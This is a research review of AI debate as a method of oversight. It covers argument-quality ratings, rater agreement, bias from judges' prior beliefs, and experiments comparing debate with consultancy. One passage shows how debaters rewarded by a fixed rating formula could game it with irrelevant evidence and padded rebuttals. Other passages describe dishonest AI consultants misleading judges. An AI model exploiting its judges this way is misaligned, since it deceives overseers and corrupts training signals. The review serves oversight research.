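A judge who rates a whole speech can overlook a weak step in the middle. De Wynter and Yuan therefore had five professional annotators extract every argument from 51 debates, including those with no stated reasons, and rate each one. *Can we trust the judge?* relies on similar ratings in its proposal to treat each claim as a small trial.

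People divide the same text differently, however. In *Argument Mining Driven Analysis of Peer-Reviews* (2020), annotators marked and labelled passages in reviews of scientific papers. Agreement was 0.86 when the researchers counted only the labels, but 0.57 when the annotators also had to agree on where each passage began and ended. Experimenters can avoid this by dividing the debate themselves and giving every rater the same list of claims.

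Rating each claim separately can also make a long argument look stronger than it is. If an argument has five steps and each independently has a 90% chance of being sound, the chance that all five are sound is only 59%. Judges therefore also need to rate the inference as a whole.

### Measuring agreement between raters

Before relying on a rating, researchers check whether different people rate the same argument similarly. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

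α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

For numerical ratings, *D*ₒ is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same argument. *D*ₑ is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the data, regardless of argument. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce. Here are two invented pairs of raters who each rate five arguments.

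| | Ratings by one person | Ratings by the other | *D*ₒ | *D*ₑ | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 2, 3, 5, 4 | 0.60 | 3.76 | 0.84 |
| Cara and Dev | 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4, 5, 4, 4, 4 | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.13 |

Cara and Dev gave identical ratings to three of the five arguments, and Ana and Ben to only two. Alpha is still much higher for Ana and Ben because they distinguished good arguments from bad ones, while Cara and Dev gave nearly everything a 4. When one language model writes both sides of every debate, the arguments may all be about equally clear, so a low alpha for clarity may reflect that similarity rather than careless rating.

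Agreement was modest even among experts. *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020) reports that three of Wachsmuth's researchers rated 320 posts from debate websites on all 15 qualities, with alpha ranging from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality. According to *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024), these three were chosen from seven candidates because they agreed with each other in a pilot, so experts chosen without that filter would probably have agreed less.

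Averaging over several raters makes the ratings more reliable. If we treat alpha as the reliability of one rater, a standard formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* raters as *k*α/[1 + (*k* − 1)α]. A reliability of 0.8 would take four raters for overall quality and twelve for emotional appeal.

De Wynter and Yuan's annotators agreed much better. Their average agreement, measured with a weighted kappa, was 0.86 on the ratings of arguments and only 0.41 on who had won. This gap is encouraging for separate ratings. However, some of the questions were easy, such as whether a debater had given any reasons at all, and the researchers had revised their instructions after a trial round with the annotators.

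High agreement doesn't make ratings accurate, because raters who all mistake jargon for evidence will agree with each other. Raters can also disagree without making a mistake. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn* argues that people with different values and experiences will reach different views of what makes a good argument. This is reasonable for ratings of emotional appeal or relevance to a political dispute. It is less convincing for ratings of factual support in a debate about a hidden story, because someone who has read the story can check them.

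### From ratings to a verdict

Judges can use their ratings as preparation for an ordinary verdict, or researchers can calculate a verdict from them. To calculate one, researchers need a weight for each rating, which they can learn from debates with known answers. They fit

log-odds that side A is right = *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*₆*d*₆

where each *d* is side A's rating for one quality minus side B's. They then have to test the weights on new debates and new judges, because six weights can easily fit accidents of a small sample.

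In a hypothetical debate about why the fish in a lake died, side A correctly blames low oxygen, and side B blames pesticide from a farm. Side A cites measurements but writes awkwardly and hardly explains why there was pesticide in the water. Side B writes well but has little evidence that the dose was lethal.

| Quality | Side A | Side B | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
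| Factual support | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Validity | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Relevance | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Response | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Clarity | 3 | 5 | −2 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Persuasiveness | 2 | 5 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 1.5, which corresponds to an 82% probability that side A is right. A judge who went by overall impression would probably have chosen side B. The calculation corrects for this by giving persuasiveness no weight and clarity very little.

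If an AI developer rewards debaters according to this formula, side B can learn to add a page of real pesticide measurements that are irrelevant to whether the dose was lethal, and judges raise its rating for factual support from 2 to 4. It can also answer a weak objection at length as if it were the strongest one, which raises its response rating from 3 to 5. The total then falls from 1.5 to −1.1, and the estimated probability that side A is right falls from 82% to 25%, even though the fish died of low oxygen.

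The weights were accurate for the old debates, in which well-supported cases were usually correct, but training changes the debates without updating the weights. Keeping the weights secret wouldn't help for long, because a learning algorithm can exploit them using only the rewards that different arguments earn. A rule that no side can win with a validity rating below 3 would stop this particular attack, since side B's rating is still 2, but debaters would then gain by making bad inferences look valid. Researchers could also keep relearning the weights from recent debates on questions with known answers, but this works only if debaters behave the same way on questions without known answers.

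Liu's experiment gives a small example of arguments that pass a rubric and still mislead. A language model scored every debate with a rubric adapted from competitive debating. If either side fell short, the researchers used the model's feedback to regenerate the debate until both sides passed. The debates with deliberate fallacies also passed, and the tactics still shifted human verdicts. Human raters might have been stricter than the model.

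### Prior beliefs affect quality ratings

Separate ratings help only if people can rate an argument's quality without being swayed by whether they agree with it. Deans-Browne and Singmann (2026, *Cognition*) tested this in three experiments, which Hedrih (2025) describes in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*. Participants in the United States stated their beliefs about political claims, such as whether abortion should be legal, and rated arguments for those claims. Good arguments gave statistical or causal evidence, while bad ones were circular or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition.

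People rated good arguments higher than bad ones, but in the first experiment their own beliefs affected the ratings about three times as much as argument quality did. In the second experiment, half of the participants rated the arguments before stating their beliefs, and the result was the same. The third experiment included arguments whose evidence partly contradicted their conclusion. For each topic, the left-leaning and right-leaning versions used nearly the same sentences in a different order but reached opposite conclusions. Participants gave higher ratings to the version that matched their own politics. This is the best reason to hide the conclusion from raters when they can judge the argument without it.

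*Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation* (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025) reports a repeat of the basic experiment with 112 people. On a six-point scale, participants rated good arguments 0.68 points higher than inconsistent ones. Each step on a seven-point belief scale raised the rating by 0.20, so the difference between the strongest disbelief and the strongest belief was 1.2 points. There was no evidence that belief affected ratings of good and inconsistent arguments differently.

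The claim that belief matters more than quality depends on comparing the entire range of belief with the difference between two kinds of argument. The inconsistent arguments contained some relevant evidence, and worse ones would have made quality look more important. If two people's beliefs differ by three steps instead of six, the effect of belief is 0.6 points, slightly less than the effect of quality. The experiments still establish that belief has a large effect. Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency in *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, in which 840 adults in the United Kingdom rated arguments about immigration.

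Letting beliefs affect a rating is sometimes rational. Deans-Browne's group cite a Bayesian model by Hahn and Oaksford in which prior beliefs should influence how good an argument seems. If a statistic contradicts everything a judge knows about a subject, the judge has some reason to doubt it. But this justifies relying on beliefs to judge whether the premises are true, and much less to judge whether the conclusion follows from them. Participants in the 2025 experiment were told to rate how well the evidence supported the conclusion, and their beliefs still had a large effect. Asking about factual support and validity separately would show how much of that effect is defensible.

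Adding up several ratings can make this bias worse, because the bias enters the total through each one. Suppose a judge's belief adds one point to every rating of one side, and the two sides would otherwise be level. With the weights in the lake example, the formula then gives the favoured side a probability of 91%.

### When quality and persuasiveness come apart

In an earlier experiment, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) measured quality and persuasiveness separately, with language models in every role. They first asked four models for their views on 300 moral dilemmas and other contentious questions, repeating each question five times and then rewording it. They kept the 145 questions on which no model changed its position after the rewording. The models then debated these questions, with a less capable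 model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

Debaters persuaded the judge more often when they argued for what they believed. The researchers had another model, GPT-5-chat, compare pairs of arguments that the same debater had written for and against its belief. It rated the arguments *against* the debater's belief as better, particularly for clarity and relevance, even though such arguments persuaded the judge less often.

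This doesn't show that the judge ignored quality, because the verdicts and the quality ratings came from different models, which may have applied different standards. The judge may also have found the debaters' positions easier to accept because it shared their moral views, as models trained on similar text often do. The questions had no answer key and no people took part, so the experiment can't show whether quality ratings would have made human judges' verdicts more accurate.

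De Wynter and Yuan compared human and model raters. Their annotators gave each argument between −2 and 2 points and named a winner. Excluding draws, people chose the side with more points as the winner 73% of the time, while four language models did so 55% of the time on average. The models' ratings also agreed poorly with the human ones. Kappa ranged from 0 to 0.6 depending on the model and the question, and the models often gave most arguments the same label.

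A total of points is a questionable standard, so the other 27% of human verdicts may not be cases where style beat substance. A debater could win on points by making many weak arguments, since eight arguments worth one point each outscore two decisive arguments worth two points each. An annotator who named the side with the decisive arguments would look inconsistent but might well be right. The debates were on topics such as whether cats are better than dogs, so nobody could check which side was right.

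Replacing human raters with models would save money but wouldn't remove the influence of beliefs. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that models rated bare assertions 6 or 7 out of 7 for persuasiveness when they agreed with them. The same models rated well-written opposing arguments 1 or 2, even when instructed to judge only the rhetoric.

### Checklists in courts and companies

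The case for separate ratings in AI debate rests partly on experience in other fields. *Blinking on the Bench* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2007) documented how courtroom judges rely on quick intuition. According to Liu and colleagues, the paper recommended checklists and a structured review of several factors to encourage slower thinking. Liu and colleagues also say that such measures have reduced the variation between judges' decisions. However, reducing variation doesn't improve decisions if the checklist leads every judge to make the same mistake.

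Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony developed a similar method for managers, called the mediating assessments protocol. In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019), they advise a company to list in advance the qualities that matter, such as the price and strategic fit of a possible acquisition. People then assess each quality separately, using facts, and as independently of each other as possible. The managers wait until all the assessments are complete before they discuss them and make an overall judgment. The protocol is meant to delay intuition until people have considered the parts, not to calculate the decision with fixed weights.

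If no fixed formula turns the ratings into a verdict, debaters can't aim at one, and the judge can notice when a side has gained points by citing irrelevant measurements. But the judge can also ignore the ratings. *When and why do people act on flawed science?* describes an experiment in which people read about two flawed studies, one on taking exams in a tidy classroom and one on exercising while learning. They rated the evidence for the tidy classroom lower but were more likely to adopt it. A debate judge could likewise rate both sides accurately and then choose the one with the weaker case.

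No study has yet shown that separate ratings make human debate judges more accurate. The closest evidence from debates is that Liu's judges were right more often when they relied on physical evidence, but that result came mostly from one story.

A fairly simple experiment could test this idea. Researchers would have judges read the same debates and randomly assign them to give a verdict immediately, write notes for five minutes first, or spend those five minutes on the six ratings. The group that writes notes is necessary because any benefit might come from the extra time rather than the ratings. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 60% to 70%, the experiment would need about 350 independent verdicts in each group, spread over many questions. Researchers could also use the data to test whether a formula that calculates verdicts from the ratings, with weights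 learned on other debates, is more accurate than the judges who gave the ratings. They should then repeat the comparison with debaters who have practised against the rating form, since a form that helps with ordinary arguments may fail against arguments written to score well on it.

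## Judges who already hold a view

Most experiments with human debate judges use questions on which the judges have no opinion, such as questions about the plot of an unfamiliar story. On questions that matter to people, a judge usually leans one way before the debate begins, which makes the verdict harder to interpret. A judge may be right because they already knew the answer, or wrong because they were too convinced of the wrong answer for even an excellent case to change their mind. Experimenters who record only the final verdict may mistakenly attribute either result to the debate.

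### A mock trial from 1972

Lawyers were arguing about judges' prior beliefs long before anyone proposed AI debate. In the English legal tradition, two opposing sides question the witnesses while the judge or jury mostly listens. In most of continental Europe, the judge reads a case file and then does most of the questioning. The legal scholar Mirjan Damaska, in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975), warns that continental judges need a tentative theory of what happened in order to ask useful questions, and may then be more receptive to testimony that fits it.

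In *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking* (1972), Thibaut, Walker and Lind tested whether having two opposing sides protects against this kind of bias. Panels of students had to decide whether a man had acted lawfully when he used force against an attacker in a tavern brawl. The researchers led half of the students to expect that the defendant was guilty. They wrote fifty short statements of fact, half suggesting that the force was justified and half that it wasn't. In the adversarial version, one student read out the 25 statements against the defendant and another read out the 25 in his favour. In the other version, one person read out all fifty.

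The two versions produced similar verdicts among students who had not been led to expect guilt. Among those who had, significantly more found the defendant guilty when one person had read out everything. The difference was largest partway through, when the students had heard only the statements against him.

Both versions in the experiment contained the same facts, so any difference between them came from having two opposing speakers. Most later work on AI debate lacks this control. When researchers compare debate with consultancy, the debate judge also sees the other side's evidence, and that extra evidence alone could produce a benefit.

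But the experiment can't show that opposing speakers make verdicts more accurate. As Damaska points out, nobody had established independently whether the force was lawful, so the students who followed their bias and convicted the defendant may have been right. He adds that the students had no reason to doubt the fifty statements, so they were weighing agreed facts rather than finding out what had happened. A debate judge has to do both, because one of the debaters is defending a falsehood.

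### Counting changes of mind

To test whether debate helps judges who already hold a view, experimenters use questions with known answers and ask each judge for an answer before and after the debate. Each judge then falls into one of four groups: stayed right, corrected, misled or stayed wrong. Accuracy alone doesn't show how many judges were corrected or misled, as the last two rows of this invented example illustrate.

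| Out of 100 judges | Procedure A | Procedure B |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed right | 55 | 35 |
| Corrected | 5 | 25 |
| Misled | 5 | 25 |
| Stayed wrong | 35 | 15 |
| Right before | 60 | 60 |
| Right after | 60 | 60 |

Procedure A changes almost no judges' minds, while Procedure B changes the minds of half of them, as often towards the false answer as towards the true one. B is far more dangerous for training an AI system, because a debater could learn which arguments caused the 25 judges who started with the correct answer to abandon it.

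Experimenters also need judges on both sides. Only judges who start wrong can be corrected, and only judges who start right can be misled. If *a* is the share who start right, *c* the share of wrong judges whom the procedure corrects and *m* the share of right judges whom it misleads, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *m*

Suppose a debate corrects 40% of the judges who start wrong and misleads 15% of those who start right. Accuracy rises by 23.5 percentage points if 30% of the judges start right, and by 12.5 points if half do. If 90% start right, it *falls* by 9.5 points. Two research groups could run the same debates and reach opposite conclusions because they recruited different people. (In practice *c* and *m* would change as well, since people who know a subject are harder to mislead.)

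### Mainstream and sceptical judges on COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues applied this design to claims about COVID-19. They surveyed 650 people and selected 68 judges, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacterial and viral aerosols than surgical masks. In the debates, one copy of GPT-4o argued that the claim was true and another argued that it was false. Both cited sources, and the judge could question them over three rounds. In consultancy, a single copy argued for one answer, which was correct about half of the time.

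The published percentages imply the following counts for the 448 sessions of each kind.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed right | 240 | 190 |
| Corrected | 74 | 79 |
| Misled | 43 | 85 |
| Stayed wrong | 91 | 94 |
| Right before | 63.2% | 61.4% |
| Right after | 70.1% | 60.0% |

Judges' final accuracy was ten points higher with debate than with consultancy. The whole advantage came from judges who started with the right answer, of whom 15% ended up wrong after debate, compared with 31% after consultancy. Among judges who started with the wrong answer, debate corrected 45% and consultancy 46%.

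The consultancy figures are averages over honest and dishonest consultants, who had very different effects. When an honest consultant contradicted a judge who was wrong, the judge switched to the correct answer 75% of the time. When a dishonest consultant contradicted a judge who was right, the judge switched to the consultant's answer 51% of the time. Compared with a lone consultant who disagreed with the judge, debate made judges much harder to mislead but also harder to correct.

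Some changes of mind probably had little to do with persuasion. Judges who were already right switched to the wrong answer in 10% of sessions even when an honest consultant agreed with them. The rate in debate was 15%, which isn't much higher.

Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement from a consultant often triggered resistance, citing a fall in accuracy from 62.8% to 58.7% in those sessions. But judges didn't resist much, since they changed their answer in about 133 of the 223 sessions in which the consultant disagreed with them. A simpler explanation is that most judges started out right, so a consultant who disagreed with them was usually wrong, and accuracy fell because judges listened.

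### Why mainstream judges seemed to benefit more

According to the paper's abstract, debate helped judges with mainstream beliefs most, by 15.2 points, and sceptical judges by 4.7. These gains are measured relative to consultancy, and they differ between the two groups almost entirely because of the judges' results under consultancy.

| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
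|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Consultancy lowered it among mainstream judges and raised it among sceptics. Calculations from the published results show that mainstream judges believed 71% of dishonest consultants and sceptics 53%, while both groups believed more than 80% of honest ones. People who accept the scientific consensus may also be more willing to trust an AI system that cites scientific papers. The difference between the groups would then reflect trust rather than how people respond to debate. It may also be due to chance, since the test of whether debate's advantage over consultancy depends on belief gave a p-value of 0.13.

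The sceptics' starting accuracy is a bigger problem for the experiment. They judged 62.0% of the claims correctly before the debates, almost as many as the mainstream judges did. General scepticism about COVID-19 evidently didn't make people much more likely to be wrong about these claims. Someone who distrusts masks, for example, will readily accept that cloth masks work poorly. So although the judges held opposing views, the experiment can't show much about whether debate changes the minds of people whose worldview leads them to the wrong answer.

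The judges' initial confidence better indicates how firmly they held a mistaken belief. After debate, judges corrected 62% of the wrong answers they had given with a confidence of up to 40 out of 100, 50% of those between 40 and 70, and 33% of those above 70. After consultancy, they corrected 42% of the wrong answers in the most confident group, but the difference from debate isn't statistically significant.

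The 896 sessions also came from only 68 people, but the tests comparing changes of mind treat the sessions as independent, so the published p-values understate the uncertainty. The version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* published at NeurIPS adds claims about climate change. Its abstract reports an advantage for debate over consultancy of 4 to 10 points across the two subjects, so the benefit on climate was presumably smaller than the 10 points on COVID-19.

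### Beliefs about the adviser

A judge may have no opinion about a question but a strong one about the AI system answering it. If a system is right 75% of the time, a judge who knows nothing about the subject can reasonably start out 75% confident in its answers. A judge who always defers to the system will be right 75% of the time but will never catch a mistake. The usual form of consultancy can't measure this tendency, because the experimenters have the consultant argue for the wrong answer half of the time.

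Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied judges who saw a model's own answers, most of which were right. They began with data from an experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people who could talk to a language model outperformed both unaided people and the model alone. On factual exam questions, participants who ended up with the correct answer had exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the model, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up with a wrong one, and those who hadn't consulted it did best. Recchia's group suspect that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This strategy can outperform both the person alone and the model alone without anyone detecting an error, and it becomes useless for oversight once the model knows everything the person does. The evidence is only suggestive, since people also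 talk longer about harder questions.

The group then gave 192 people difficult questions with two possible answers and let them talk to GPT-3.5. Half also read a short argument for each answer, written by the same model. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only talked to it were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model, so their own judgment seems to have introduced more errors than it corrected. Those who also read the arguments were right 73% of the time, which isn't significantly different from the model's 75% and gives no sign that the arguments helped people improve on the model. The arguments contained no rebuttals, much like the single-turn debates that had failed to help in Parrish's experiment.

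The main experiment gave judges more time and better tools. A total of 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions each over several weeks, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, a constructed language. They stated how likely each answer was, read an answer by GPT-4, researched the question online and then gave a final probability. Half of them also received questions from GPT-4 that were meant to guide their research. To measure changes of mind, Recchia and colleagues planned to use the logit of the probability given to the correct answer,

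log[*p*/(1 − *p*)]

on which a move from 90% to 99% counts slightly more than one from 50% to 90%. The researchers found no overall benefit from the guidance. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, *even when those answers were wrong*.

This challenges the idea that people can correct for their trust in a system by checking its claims. Someone who expects an answer to be right may search for support and stop when they find some. But neither experiment tested a debate with rebuttals, and Recchia and colleagues write that one can conclude little from their results about the prospects of scalable oversight in general. Debate could do better because the opponent has a reason to find the evidence that a trusting judge wouldn't look for. To test this, experimenters would have to tell judges, before the debate begins, which answer the usually reliable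 system prefers.

### Beliefs about unfamiliar technology

Carro and colleagues came closer to testing mistaken beliefs, because their judges' general views did predict their answers. The judges first chose between two statements about a broad topic, such as whether anyone has built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two narrower statements, in this case that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so held back an existing market, or that it funded exploratory research and gave up. Across all the human experiments, the general belief matched the narrower answer 67% of the time.

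The researchers instructed the debaters to stay consistent with the general belief behind their answer. The dishonest debater therefore had to argue that nobody had built a reliable supersonic airliner, while the honest one could cite Concorde. This made the dispute clear, but it also let one well-known fact refute the dishonest side's whole position. In many real disputes, the dishonest side could accept the well-known facts and be wrong about a detail. No outside experts checked the statements.

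Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among the 80 who questioned a consultant. These percentages imply the following counts, shown with those of Rahman's group for comparison.

| | Judges who started wrong and were corrected | Judges who started right and were misled |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
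| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |

In both experiments, debate did not correct a larger share of mistaken judges than consultancy did, but it misled far fewer of the judges who were initially right. The two research groups used different topics, debaters and judges, so their matching results are stronger evidence than either result alone.

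Most of the net gain in Carro's debate group came from the 45 judges who held the false general belief. The number of them who were right rose from 9 to 20, which still left more than half of them wrong. Among the 47 who held the true general belief, the number who were right rose from 29 to 33.

### Better than before, but better than chance?

The p-value of 0.028 for debate comes from McNemar's test, which uses only the judges who changed their answers and compares the 19 who were corrected with the 4 who were misled. If debate pushed judges equally in both directions, such an uneven split would be unlikely, even after a correction for the many tests in the paper.

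After the debate, 53 of the 92 judges (57.6%) were right. Random guessing would give a result at least this far from 50%, in either direction, about 18% of the time. The 95% interval runs from about 47% to 67%, so on these data alone the final verdicts might have been no more accurate than guesses.

The improvement looks large partly because the group started so low, at 41.3%, while the experiment's other four groups all started between 50% and 52%. If the low start was bad luck, which is quite possible (*p* ≈ 0.12), the group would probably have done better the next time even without a debate, because some judges who had guessed wrong would guess again and happen to be right. This effect is called regression to the mean.

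Regression to the mean probably explains around 4 of the 16 percentage points and is unlikely to explain them all. Of the 92 judges, 23 changed their answer. If they had merely been guessing again, they would have given up right answers as readily as wrong ones, so we would expect about 13.5 of them to have started wrong and 9.5 to have started right, for a net gain of 4 correct verdicts. The actual split was 19 to 4, for a net gain of 15. A split this uneven would happen by chance only about one time in a hundred.

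Two further groups, 232 people in total, provide a second check. They also read a debate and gave a new answer on their own before discussing it with others. Their accuracy rose from 51.3% to 59.1%, and they had no unusually low starting score to recover from. Neither group's gain was significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests, and one group improved much less than the other. In all three groups combined, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, and the final figure is clearly above chance (*p* ≈ 0.002). A gain of 8 to 10 points is therefore a better estimate of debate's effect on these judges than the 16 points in the abstract, and it is close to the seven points that Rahman's group found.

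### Comparing debate directly with consultancy

Carro and colleagues report no direct test of debate against consultancy for human judges. The rough calculation given earlier provides some evidence that debate improved accuracy more than consultancy did, but the final accuracies don't differ significantly. The difference in the share of initially right judges who were misled, 11% compared with 44%, is much clearer (p ≈ 0.002). Picking that comparison out of Carro's data alone would be suspicious, but Rahman's group had already found the same difference.

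The two groups weren't well matched, however. Among judges with a false general belief, 20.0% started with the right answer in the debate group and 37.5% in the consultancy group. The paper describes how the researchers randomly assigned people to subtopics within a topic, but not how they divided people between debate and consultancy. If different kinds of people ended up in the two groups, they might have responded differently to any argument. The formula above can at least correct for the different starting points. If debate had corrected and misled judges at the same rates in a group that started at 51.3%, as the consultancy group did, it would have raised accuracy by about 12 points instead of 16.

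### A related question that nobody debated

A judge who learns something from a debate should be able to apply it to related questions. To test this, Carro's group had another 89 people read a debate on one subtopic and then answer a question about a related one. For example, after reading the debate about American policy on supersonic flight, a judge might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Before the debate, 50.6% were right about the debated subtopic, and afterwards 58.4% were right about the related one.

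The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the evidence is weak. The 58.4% isn't significantly above chance (95% interval 49% to 67%). It is almost identical to the 57.6% for judges who answered the debated question, but the difference could be anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other. The questions before and after were also different, so some of the rise might be because the later ones were easier. The researchers could check this, because other participants answered questions from the same pool before seeing any arguments.

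Even a clear result wouldn't necessarily mean that judges had become better at judging debates. Judges who answer the related question correctly have applied a fact they learned, which is useful. For example, anyone who learns from the debate that Concorde carried passengers can work out that a supersonic airliner could have crashed on a commercial flight. The researchers built this connection into every topic by making both false statements depend on the same false belief.

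### What a stronger experiment would do

Experimenters could avoid the unequal starting points by recording each judge's first answer before assigning the judge to debate or consultancy. If they randomly divide the judges who started right between the two procedures, and do the same with those who started wrong, both groups begin with the same accuracy. Some judges should also answer twice with nothing relevant in between, to measure regression to the mean directly. Others should give only a final answer, because committing to a first answer may make people more reluctant to change their minds.

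The experiment should also include the comparison from 1972, in which some judges read a single neutral writer's presentation of both sides' evidence and arguments, and others read the same material as a debate. If the two groups did equally well, the benefit of debate over consultancy would come from seeing both sides, and developers might get it with less effort from one balanced summary. But an AI developer can't be sure that the writer is neutral, whereas each debater has a reason to expose what the other leaves out. A summary by a writer who secretly favours one side would therefore be another useful comparison.

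Such an experiment would need many judges. If debate misleads 15% of judges who start out right and consultancy misleads 31%, researchers would need about 105 such judges in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To have the same chance of detecting a difference between correcting 35% and 45% of judges who start out wrong, they would need about 370 of those judges in each condition. Carro's debate group had 54 judges who started out wrong, and only some of them held their mistaken view with any confidence.

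## Attention, workload, tools and training of judges

Judges with no prior opinion can still get a debate wrong because of the conditions they work in. They may skim the fourth turn because the first three were tedious, or forget an objection before the reply to it appears. Human factors is the study of how tasks, equipment and working conditions lead people to make such errors. In one of the field's early successes, psychologists in the Second World War worked out why American bomber pilots kept causing accidents by retracting the landing gear after touching down. The pilots had meant to raise the wing flaps, but the two controls were next to each other and looked alike. The psychologists recommended giving each control a distinctive shape.

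### The steps in a verdict

Human factors researchers often start with a task analysis, in which they divide a job into steps and ask what each step demands and how it can go wrong. A simple version for a debate judge might look like this.

| Step | What the judge must do | Typical failure | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Take in both sides' statements | Skimming a long turn | Shorter turns |
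| Remember | Keep track of unanswered objections | Forgetting that one side never replied | A list of open objections beside the text |
| Check | Compare claims with the evidence | Accepting a quotation that doesn't support the claim | Each quotation next to its claim |
| Decide | Weigh the arguments and answer the question | Answering a different question | The question repeated next to the answer buttons |

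Judges can't make up for a failure at one step by doing later steps well. A judge who skipped a reply will think the objection stands, however carefully they weigh the arguments. In Irving and Askell's trial debate, the layperson who believed the liar had misunderstood the question before weighing any arguments.

Judges may also misunderstand what they are supposed to decide. Liu and colleagues sorted 242 written explanations by the task each judge seemed to have in mind. In 46 of them, the judge looked for clues that weren't in the story, and in 13 the judge considered only how well each side had argued. These counts are rough, since the two researchers initially agreed on only 70% of the explanations. The judge's idea of the task was not clearly related to accuracy.

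### Watching judges work

A task analysis suggests where judges might fail, and a think-aloud protocol, in which judges say what they are thinking as they read, can show where they actually do. It would probably have revealed the layperson's misunderstanding as soon as it arose. But talking slows people down, and asking them to justify their thoughts, rather than just report them, may change how they reason. It therefore makes sense to use the method with a dozen judges to find problems, then count how often those problems occur in a larger group that works in silence.

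Software can record how long each turn stays open, whether judges scroll back and which sources they click on. Researchers can easily collect these logs from thousands of people, but the logs are hard to interpret because a judge who spends two minutes on a paragraph may be checking it closely, struggling to understand it or not reading at all.

Workload questionnaires measure how hard the job feels. The best known is NASA-TLX, which asks for ratings from 0 to 100 of mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how badly people think they performed. In the full version, people also compare the six items in all 15 possible pairs and pick the one in each pair that mattered more. An item's weight *w* is the number of times they picked it, and with *r* as its rating,

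workload = (*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₆*r*₆)/15

Suppose judges are equally accurate with two interfaces, but their average workload score is 66 with one and 40 with the other. The first interface may well cause more mistakes after three hours of judging, which a short experiment wouldn't detect. But a low score can also be a bad sign, because a judge who ignores half of the debate will find the work easy too.

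To find out what causes judges' mistakes, experimenters have to deliberately vary the judging conditions. They could show judges the same arguments with or without a list of open objections, and give them three minutes or ten to decide. If the list helps most when time is short, judges were probably losing track of the objections. Varying only the length of a debate is harder, because a longer debate usually contains more arguments as well as more words.

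More time per verdict also means fewer verdicts. AISI asks whether time to reflect still improves training when judges give fewer verdicts as a result, and whether judges can learn how long to spend on each choice. Its agenda cites research suggesting that people should make both very easy and very hard choices quickly. More thought adds little to an easy choice, and it may not help enough with a very hard one to justify the time.

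### How laboratories keep judges attentive

Carro and colleagues told debaters to keep each turn within 100 words to keep judges attentive. With three turns per side, a judge had about 600 words to read. Liu's debates were about 610 to 830 words long, and judges had to open the turns in order. Each turn started a countdown based on a reading speed of 600 words a minute, and judges couldn't continue until it ended. They could look back at earlier turns, which made the debate easier to remember.

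The countdown only prevented judges from clicking straight through. A judge could wait for every countdown and still exceed 400 words a minute, which Liu's group treated as the upper limit of normal reading. The group excluded 29 people for this reason. It also asked everyone what had happened in the story, and only two of 400 people failed. But the question was about the central event, such as the disappearance of a necklace, so anyone who had read the opening turn could probably answer it. A question about the final rebuttal would be a better test of attention.

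Excluding people after they have read the debate can also distort a comparison. If wordy arguments make people skim, a limit on reading speed removes more judges from the wordy debates than from the others, and the remaining groups are no longer comparable. Liu excluded only 29 people, so this can't have changed the results much. A larger experiment could avoid the problem by measuring reading speed on a practice text and excluding people before assigning them to a debate.

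Liu's judges also completed a four-turn practice debate, after which they saw the right answer and advice on comparing the two sides' evidence. They earned $4.50 for an expected 15 minutes of work, plus $0.50 for a correct verdict. The bonus is a weak reason to read carefully, because if extra effort raised a judge's accuracy from 60% to 70%, it would earn them only five cents more on average, equal to ten seconds of base pay.

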